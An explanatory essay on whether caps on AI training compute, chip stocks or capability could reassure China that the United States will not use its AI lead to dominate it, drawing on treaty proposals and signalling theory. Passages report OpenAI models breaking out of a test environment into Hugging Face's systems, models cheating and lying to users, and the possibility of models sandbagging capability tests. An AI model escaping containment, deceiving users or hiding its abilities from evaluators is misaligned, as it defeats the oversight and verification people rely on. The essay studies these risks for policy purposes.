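# Caps on AI compute and capability as assurances to a rival that fears AI dominance

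## The gap in chips and models, and the fear it creates

A compute cap limits the computing power that a state, or the companies on its territory, may use to build and run artificial intelligence. A capability ceiling limits what the resulting systems may be able to do. Most advocates of such limits want protection against AI that nobody can control, but limits could also serve diplomacy between rivals. The United States leads in AI and China follows. If Chinese leaders expect Washington to turn its lead into lasting power over them, they have reason to race harder, steal or sabotage. If the United States limited its own chips, training runs or models, it might convince them that it will not press its advantage. Scholars of international politics call this kind of commitment, a promise not to exploit a rival's restraint, an assurance. Whether a cap could provide it depends on what the American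 lead consists of and what a rival fears from it.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Finding the right numbers and then using them both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, carry out thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few. Compute means the calculation these chips perform.

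The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Engineers measure a job in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take one H100 some 665 years at full speed, and ten thousand of them 24 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates ten thousand H100s with a site that draws about 10 megawatts.

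Developers have built better models largely by using more compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-4. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that GPT-4 needed roughly 25,000 chips and that a single leading model might need millions by 2030. Better methods matter too. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scores far above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capability, although its training took about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4's.

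Training uses compute in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, it practises tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it does. Compute has shifted quickly towards post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

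Running a model takes compute, so the number of chips a country has limits how many copies it can run at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares these copies to a workforce, in which a country with ten times the compute can field about ten times as many AI "employees" as a rival with an equally good model. A country can therefore match its rival's model and still be less powerful.

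Research experiments use the rest of the compute. Before a laboratory commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas on smaller ones, and many of the ideas fail. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stem from its gap in compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that a laboratory short of chips runs fewer experiments and so trains fewer good researchers, and that the good ones leave for places with more chips.

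### The lead in models

Analysts usually measure the model gap by how many months ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Its evaluators used nine benchmarks, two of which they had reason to think no developer had trained on.

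Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. Axios headlined its report *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third on one widely used index that month but fell to ninth by mid-September after a round of American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who put the gap at a record low of 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. But by late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months as Washington tightened its controls.

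Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. DeepSeek's best score on LiveBench was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, but it is unclear from the scores how long the last two points take to gain. Converting points into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the best openly downloadable models, a category in which Chinese companies lead, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 index points and by four months since January 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so just after a big release the gap in points is large although little time has passed.

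The choice of test matters at least as much. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in a web browser's code, it never gained the ability to run commands of its own choosing, which the American models did about 20 times. The evaluation was small, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Still, hacking is closer than coding web pages to what a rival state worries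 about.

All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers from China's AI industry suspect American firms have stronger systems in-house. If so, Beijing cannot see the lead that matters most to it. For published models, four to nine months is a fair estimate of the American lead in 2026.

### The lead in chips

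Estimates of the American lead over China in AI chips range from about three to one to ten to one or more. Goujon and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%, or five to one. They also find that American firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by five to one in 2022 and 2023 and by ten to one in 2025. CSIS projected 14.3 million American accelerators and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, or about three to one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten to one in total FLOP.

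CSIS's ratio compares numbers of chips, so it understates the gap in computing power, because American chips are faster. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which would narrow the gap. Ownership is also only partly known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to small firms and unidentified owners. A count by territory also misses the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad.

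The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts new chips or existing stocks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. In its results, as reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, the United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips into China, ten times as much if smuggling went on at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips. The size of the lead therefore already depends partly on American policy.

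China cannot quickly close the gap with chips from its own factories. Goujon and colleagues estimate that it could make the processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027 if it gave them a quarter of its suitable production capacity. On much more favourable assumptions, they estimate more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to autumn 2025. A shortage of the special memory that AI chips need could reduce Chinese output further, and Epoch AI notes that China's leading developers have never used mostly domestic chips.

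Despite the wide gap in chips, the gap in models has been fairly narrow. Chinese laboratories have found more efficient methods, obtained foreign chips, and used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The CSIS paper adds that national chip totals may be the wrong thing to watch, because China could gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the largest American training runs of the time, about 100,000 chips, while remaining far behind overall. The paper predicts that this approach will fail once a run needs millions of chips.

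### Two fears

One fear governments have about advanced AI is that a rival state might use it to gain a lasting advantage and impose its will. The CSIS paper describes strategic planners as thinking that the first country to build human-level AI would found a "hundred-year dynasty". China has already faced a smaller version of this problem. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which the Americans could see China's weaknesses but China could not see theirs or repair flaws it had no means of finding.

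The second fear is that AI will escape human control, whoever built it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without any instruction to attack it. Goujon and colleagues think that a shared fear of such events is nudging Washington and Beijing towards talks.

Safety rules can ease a rival's fear of runaway AI without easing its fear of American dominance. Astral Codex Ten's essay estimates that proposed American rules, such as tests of whether a model can attack critical infrastructure, would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. A country able to train a model ten times bigger than China's best could then still train one about 9.8 times bigger. The essay presents this as good news for Americans, because the rules would barely reduce their lead. The tests would also help an official in Beijing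 who worries about runaway AI, but if he worries about what Washington will do with AI that obeys it, he would still face nearly the same lead, and the American models would be more obedient.

### Whether a few months could decide anything

A lead of several months would frighten few people in most technologies. The argument for fearing it in AI is that AI systems may come to do AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that progress becomes four times faster once models can do most of the research, and that the leader reaches this point six months before the follower. When the follower gets there, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old speed. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has quadrupled. If the leader also has several times the chips, it can run more automated researchers and more experiments, and the follower may end up more than six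 months behind.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, imagines China staying three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Its *Why America Wins* attributes this to compute. In the scenario, China steals American methods and even finished models but never quite catches up.

Others doubt that such a lead would last or amount to dominance. Astral Codex Ten's essay points out that most advances by one country soon reach the other through publication or theft. Goujon and colleagues regard the belief that America can "lock in" its advantage as hubris. China controls much of the world's supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and could cut off the supplies America needs to build robots and other machines that use AI in the physical economy. It is also putting cheaper models to work in factories, where a slightly more capable model in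 an American data centre may matter little.

It is also unclear whether Beijing sees the matter this way. An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that Chinese leaders do not really believe in runaway progress, since people who did would not accept a lag of one or two years so calmly. But the essay predates Mythos. By August 2026, Goujon and colleagues described new urgency in China about the frontier, because a country that is behind cannot simply wait out a weakness in its security. They also expected China to have a Mythos-class model within months.

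Both camps can accept that the follower will reach any given level of capability a few months late. They disagree about whether the leader could use those months to do something the follower could not later undo, such as gaining a lasting foothold in the follower's military networks. Nobody has evidence that settles this, and a cautious government could fear such a move without thinking it likely.

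American policy does little to reassure such a government. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead allows, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better. If the leader cannot say how large a lead would be enough, the follower has no reason to think that the leader will ever stop trying to extend it.

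## What a cap can limit: training runs, chip stocks or capability

Washington has not stated a point at which it would stop, and a cap would set one. The cap could limit the compute used to train a single model, the number of chips a country holds, or what its finished models can do. The choice matters to a rival because a country that keeps to one of these limits can still pull ahead in the other two.

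### Training caps

A training cap limits the total FLOP used to make one model. A developer can calculate the total before training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time, and inspectors with access to the chips can check it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists both points among the reasons for capping compute. MIRI wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

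It is harder to decide which operations belong to a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, counts every process that adjusts the model's internal numbers. That includes post-training as well as pre-training, and a cap that left out post-training would miss most of what the leading American companies now spend on training. Number formats matter too, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the longer, more precise 16-bit ones. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching format.

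In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap that counts more of the compute behind a model. His method, set out in an appendix, includes the compute spent on preparing the training data. If another AI wrote some of that data, the compute behind that AI counts too, and so on back to a point where a person made a significant change. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives its own guidelines in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Aguirre finds them less precise than his and thinks they leave out more compute.

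The choice of rule would affect the two countries differently. Suppose a laboratory spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP training a small model on answers from a large one that took 5 × 10^26. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, the small model appears to use half of a 10^24 allowance. Aguirre's definition also counts the large model's compute, which brings the total to about 500 times the allowance. Aguirre's definition would therefore close off distillation to Chinese laboratories. They might also struggle to comply with it, because American companies seldom publish how much compute a model took.

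A developer could also split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the cap, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One remedy they describe is to seal a secure processor in with each chip. The processor would attach a digital receipt to every intermediate result, with a running total of the operations so far. An auditor could then trace a finished model back to its random initial weights and add up the operations used to train it. Nobody has built such hardware yet, and doing so would take several years of research.

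A training cap limits the size of a training run and little else. A country subject to the cap could still buy any number of chips, train any number of models below the limit and run any number of copies. The cap also wouldn't apply to models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would let people continue using them. Each country would keep the best models it had when the treaty took effect.

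### The proposed numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for making AI agreements enforceable. Four specify thresholds, while the rest focus on verification and leave the number open. The four are the proposals by Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre describes that plan as channelling all frontier development through a single international body. In the table, "ban" means that an activity is prohibited, and "supervision" means that it needs a licence or monitoring.

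| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans speeds above | Supervision starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | no limit | 10^22 FLOP; sites above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit | no separate level |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

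The bans on training runs set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On Epoch AI's estimates, the highest limit would allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's. A limit of 10^25 would have ruled out GPT-4 in 2023, and the lowest is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues chose the lowest numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The draft's limit is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That model was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues do not think models trained at the limit with 2025 methods are dangerous, but they want a margin because methods will improve before any treaty takes effect. MIRI imagines that happening in one to two years,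 and concedes that the number is still a gamble.

The draft's lower thresholds serve other purposes. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers models that existed before the treaty. Anyone can download many of these, so governments cannot stop people using them, but they can stop people retraining them heavily. Supervision begins at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach that by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would allow only methods on an approved list, which would give them a chance to notice a new method that might reveal a breach of the draft's ban on some AI research. Since either side's inspectors could refuse, each government could veto the other country's medium-sized training runs.

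The 10^25 figure is less clearly a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as one, but in the paper it comes from, Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, introduce it as a number that regulatory proposals often cite and that brings closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to decide which models face extra duties. Al Ramiah and colleagues mostly argue for measuring compute, which they say is objective, already used in existing rules and something governments can act on before a dangerous model exists.

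Aguirre set his cap at 10^27 FLOP because no system had used that much compute when he wrote. He wants it to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and he doubts that it could do more. He points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A cap would have to be quite low to keep developers from building human-level AI, so he relies on safety regulation and strict liability for harm to do that instead.

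The capability that a given compute cap allows can also change within a few years. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it equated with ChatGPT. Two years later, DeepSeek came close to the best models in the world with only three times that compute. All the proposals allow for revision. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

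Which country a cap restricts also depends on its level. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the American lead in chips would hardly affect the size of a run, because even 1,000 H100s working at half their top speed reach that total in 23 days. To reach 10^27, the same 1,000 chips would need more than 60 years, a hundred thousand would need 231 days, and a million would need 23. A cap at that level would restrict the largest American companies soon and most Chinese ones much later, if at all.

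### Limits on speed and on stocks of chips

A stock cap limits how many AI chips a state or a site may hold, counted in H100-equivalents. The case for limiting sites is that a small cluster takes much longer to do the same computation. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to perform 10^24 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s at half speed need 20,000 seconds, or under six hours. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the 16 chips because they assume faster 8-bit operations.

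On either figure, breaking a 10^24 cap with 16 chips would take years. The draft therefore lets anyone hold up to 16 H100s without inspection and requires every larger cluster to sit in a declared facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a building, have a fast link between them or work together on a task, so three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory, so that nobody can evade the rule with slow chips that can hold large models.

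The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A lower limit, such as the eight that Scher and colleagues mention, would be safer, but smaller sites are harder to find. MIRI admits that even a limit of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

None of the four proposals limits the total number of chips a country may hold. Under the draft treaty, a state could have millions of them in its declared facilities. The closest thing to a national cap is an optional limit on how many AI chips factories may produce each year, set high enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. It is meant to stop a state from stockpiling chips that it could use for a forbidden project after leaving the treaty. Because chips last only a few years, a production limit would eventually cap the total as well. For example, a country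 that received a million chips a year and retired each one after four years would never hold more than four million.

A stock cap limits a country's total computing, which makes it a poor substitute for a training cap. One H100 at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A treaty that relied on a stock cap alone to keep a country below 10^24 FLOP a year would have to leave it with about 63 H100s, which would end its AI industry. A million H100s would let the country run AI throughout its economy, but they would also allow 16 training runs of 10^27 FLOP a year.

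The unit is also a problem, because H100-equivalents measure calculation speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers a chip works on. They leave out memory and the connections between chips, which determine how long a chip waits for data. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this but think both are too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger. If China had to make its AI chips with too little fast memory, a count in H100-equivalents would overstate the computing power of its stock. Negotiators would also have to decide who counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

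Limits on speed fall between a training cap and a stock cap. Aguirre would let no AI system compute faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, about as fast as 100,000 H100s. He wants to limit how fast any one system can run, so a country with enough chips could still run ten such systems side by side. *A Narrow Path* sets its limit at 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. If that limit applies to the clusters that train models, it is stricter than the plan's training cap of 10^27 operations, because a cluster at full speed would perform only about 3 × 10^26 operations a year and need more than three years to reach the cap. A speed limit of this kind doesn't restrict a model's final size, but it gives other countries time to notice a large training run.

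### Capability ceilings

A capability ceiling bans building or running any model that exceeds an agreed level on agreed tests. Of the three kinds of cap, it most directly limits what a rival fears. An official in Beijing who worries that American models will break into Chinese networks cares little about how many operations it took to train them. A ceiling would also keep working when better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, if anyone could do it.

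MIRI objects that a model can be tested only after it is built, and by then a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. MIRI has runaway AI in mind, but rival states would face a similar problem. A government whose new model exceeded the ceiling would already have it, and would have to convince the other side that it had deleted every copy of a file small enough to fit on a portable disk.

Forecasts made before training do not solve this. Developers use scaling laws, which are rules fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a larger model will guess the next word. MIRI points out that nobody can reliably turn this into a prediction of what the model will be able to do in the world. Scaling laws also apply only while methods and data stay the same, and both are improving fast.

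Tests during training are a partial answer. Scher and colleagues' draft would add a capability check to a training cap by letting the technical body ask for copies of a partly trained model in the supervised range and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. But abilities may emerge late in training or during post-training, so a model that passed an early test would need to be tested again.

Rivals that agreed to a ceiling would also have to settle who does the testing. Washington already tests Chinese models, because Chinese companies release many of their best ones for anyone to download. Beijing lacks equal access because the strongest American models stay on their makers' computers, and outsiders use them with safeguards switched on. A mutual ceiling would require American companies to show Chinese or joint testers their best models, including unreleased ones. The tests would be sensitive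 too, because a state that contributed its hardest hacking tasks would reveal which software flaws it knew about.

The tests would also have to keep distinguishing strong models from stronger ones. Many soon stop doing so because models score near the maximum, where further progress hardly changes the result. In the simulated network attack, the strongest American models already come within four steps of completing all 32. A treaty could in principle set a ceiling of 30 steps, but a far more dangerous model might complete only two more. The browser test leaves more room to measure progress, since the American models succeeded only about half the time. Still, a treaty would need a steady supply of harder tests, and both governments would have to agree on each new one.

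The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, a measure with no maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* traces the best result from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, with a doubling every 129 days since 2023. METR considers its results above 16 hours less reliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. It could give Claude Mythos Preview, a version of the model that alarmed Chinese security experts, only a lower bound of 16 hours.

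The best American models lead the best Chinese ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, seven months of progress multiplies it by about three. If the best Chinese model had a time horizon of 16 hours, the best American one would be at about 50, far into the range where METR's figures are unreliable. Both governments could see that each model had passed 16 hours, but not by how much. To measure 50 hours properly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than a working week, and people willing to spend that long on them.

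Testing for a ceiling also reverses the usual incentives. Companies normally want high scores, and evaluators worry that developers have trained their models on the questions. Under a ceiling, a developer close to the limit would want a low score. It could train a model to fail certain kinds of question, or make its full ability available only to users with a password. A model might do something similar on its own if it could tell a test from ordinary use and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially those that reason at length before answering, sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. This gives treaty inspectors a reason to doubt poor results, though it does not show that models will hide their abilities from them.

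This reflects a general weakness of tests, which can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have lacked the right instructions, tools or time. MIRI lists poor elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, among the main difficulties of evaluation. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, while a ceiling needs an upper bound. A model may also do better if it can spend more compute on a question, so one that stays below the ceiling with the testers' compute might exceed it when run by a state with many more chips.

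Tests are more plausible as a way to adjust a compute cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower the cap whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Broad tests would be enough for this, because nobody would have to identify the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. Frontier Model Forum guidance instead treats a large training compute total as a reason to test a model directly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, 2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided on the role compute should play, although they generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes.

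### Which cap bounds which source of power

Suppose that a ceiling or a low training cap has left the United States and China with equally good models. The United States has 5 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, which matches Epoch AI's five-to-one ratio. Each country uses half its chips to run the model and half for experiments, and each copy of the model needs ten H100s. These round figures are illustrative. The United States could run 250,000 copies and China 50,000. At half their peak speed, the American experimental chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP every 13 minutes, or 108 a day, and the Chinese chips could complete 22 a day.

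The ratio stays at five to one wherever the two governments set the training cap. If researchers can still look for better methods, the country with 108 experiments a day is likely to find more of them, and its models will improve under the same cap. A training cap therefore limits the size of each model but leaves the United States with the larger workforce and research programme.

Unlike a cap on training runs, a stock cap limits how many chips a country has but not how many it can use to train one model. If both countries held a million H100-equivalents, they could run equal numbers of copies and experiments, but either could also put all its chips into a single model. A million H100s at half speed would take under 12 days to match the compute used for Grok 4. If both countries did this, the one with better methods would have the better model. A limit on speed would slow such a run without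 preventing it, while a capability ceiling would forbid the result but depend on tests that may not detect it.

A rival that fears large numbers of AI workers therefore gains little from a training cap. One that fears a single model able to break into its networks gains little from a cap on chip stocks, unless the cap is so low that neither country could do much with AI.

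## What makes a cap reassuring to a rival that fears dominance

Even if Washington chose a cap that limits what Beijing fears most, Chinese officials could still doubt it. The cap might require the Americans to give up nothing, inspectors might miss a breach, or the next president might cancel it. Political scientists have studied such doubts since the early Cold War, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

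### Why threats need assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* why a state that makes threats also has to make promises. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, he imagines someone who says "One more step and I shoot". The threat works only if the other person believes he will be safe if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and some reason to shoot first. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, adds that the victim may also need to know what the other side does not want from him.

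Washington uses export controls and sanctions to pressure China, and it would like Chinese laboratories to stop copying American models. If Beijing believes that the United States will use its lead to dominate China whatever China does, it gains nothing by holding back. Brundage and Werner (2025) write in *America First Meets Safety First* that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies into one national champion, bring forward an invasion of Taiwan or even go to war. The two did not think Beijing had reached that point in April 2025, and they urged Washington to reassure Chinese leaders that it did not mean to destabilise their authority.

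Good intentions would not be enough to reassure a rival because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in American software so that Americans can repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

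Governments often miss this effect in their own case. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country that planned no aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. Acheson said no, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. An American official who thinks that only aggressors need fear a democracy's lead in AI makes the same argument, and will take Chinese alarm as a sign of guilt.

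According to Jervis, the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of exploitation, meaning the loss a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, while a vulnerable one has to react to ambiguous signs. A leader can therefore reassure a rival in two ways. It can show that it does not want dominance, or it can make the rival less vulnerable in case the leader does want it. In the late 1950s some American analysts took the second approach. They argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a Soviet government whose missiles could survive an attack would have less reason to fire them early.

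### What accepting a cap reveals

A government's acceptance of a cap is evidence that it does not seek dominance only if a government that did would be less likely to accept. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington seeks dominance. They also think Washington would accept a certain cap 20% of the time if it sought dominance and 80% of the time if it did not. In 100 such cases, Washington would seek dominance in 50 and accept the cap in 10 of those. It would also accept in 40 of the other 50. Washington seeks dominance in 10 of the 50 cases where it accepts, so its acceptance should lower the officials' estimate from 50% to 20%.

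A refusal should raise Chinese officials' estimate to 80%, since 40 of the 50 governments that refuse seek dominance. If the officials began at 90%, a signature would lower their estimate only to 69%. Nobody can measure such percentages, but the calculation shows that how far a signature moves a given starting estimate depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, here one to four. If the rates were 90% and 95%, a signature would move the estimate only from 50% to 49%.

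Theorists call a gesture that separates the two kinds of government a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can send one. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money or giving something up in advance, as a government does when it mobilises troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. With a cap, a president might tie their hands by promising voters to keep it, or sink costs by closing data centres before the treaty takes effect.

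The sacrifice must also be greater for a government that seeks dominance than for one that does not. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take more risks to achieve cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A flat payment would not distinguish the two. If Washington gave China $100 billion, the money would cost both kinds of American government the same, and a government that planned to dominate might even pay more willingly because it would gain more from China's misplaced trust. A cap on the American lead would distinguish them, because a government that seeks dominance would lose its main objective, while one that wants only security and prosperity would lose much less.

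### How large the concession has to be

A hostile state can easily fake good intentions with a small concession, but a large concession is dangerous to make. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the 2005 version of Kydd's model, which addresses this problem. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one. In the second round, each state gets 0 if both defect, and a state that cooperates while the other defects gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. The first-round payoffs are the same, multiplied by a fraction s.

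Suppose each state gives the other only a 25% chance of being benign, and the stakes in the first round are s times those in the second. A hostile state that exploits its partner at once can expect 0.25 × 2s, or 0.5s. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect to lose 0.5s in the first round and then gain 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, by exploiting a partner it has fooled, so it will pretend only if s is below 0.5. A benign state that cooperates can expect to lose 0.25s in the first round and gain 0.5 in the second. If it defects, it can expect to gain 0.25s and get no cooperation afterwards, so it will cooperate as long as s is below 1. When s is between 0.5 and 1, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so two benign states can recognise each other.

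Kydd showed that some such range exists however little the two sides trust each other. But with these payoffs, if there is only a 10% chance that the other side is benign, s has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. A cap below that range would require so little that a government bent on dominance would accept it to win trust. A peaceful government that distrusted China would refuse a cap above it. Negotiators cannot measure the stakes of an AI treaty that precisely.

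Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Players who began with little trust also cooperated less, although in theory they should have needed only a smaller first step. Governments may behave differently, but if officials are equally slow to trust, a signature that should cut their estimate to 20% might leave it nearer 40%.

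Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, doubts that reassurance is usually safe. He argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. His cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies. AI does not meet the first condition well, because a model that can repair a network can usually break into one. American companies would buy chips for business whether or not their government sought dominance, so Beijing can infer little about Washington's motives from these purchases, and Washington would have to give up a lot to show that its motives were harmless.

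### Four tests

The more a rival could lose, the more trust it needs. In a single round of the game above, a benign state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be benign. If it would lose 10 instead of 1 when exploited, it would need to be 91% sure. In the earlier example, the American signature raised China's confidence from 50% to 80%. That would not be enough if China would lose 10 if exploited, but it would be enough if some safeguard reduced the loss to 3, because the threshold would then be 75%.

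A cap can reassure a rival in two ways, by limiting the damage a hostile leader could do and by revealing the leader's motives. It limits the damage if it restricts what the rival fears, the rival can check that the leader is complying, and undoing the cap takes longer than the rival needs to respond. To reveal motives, it must require a sacrifice that falls mainly on a leader that wants dominance.

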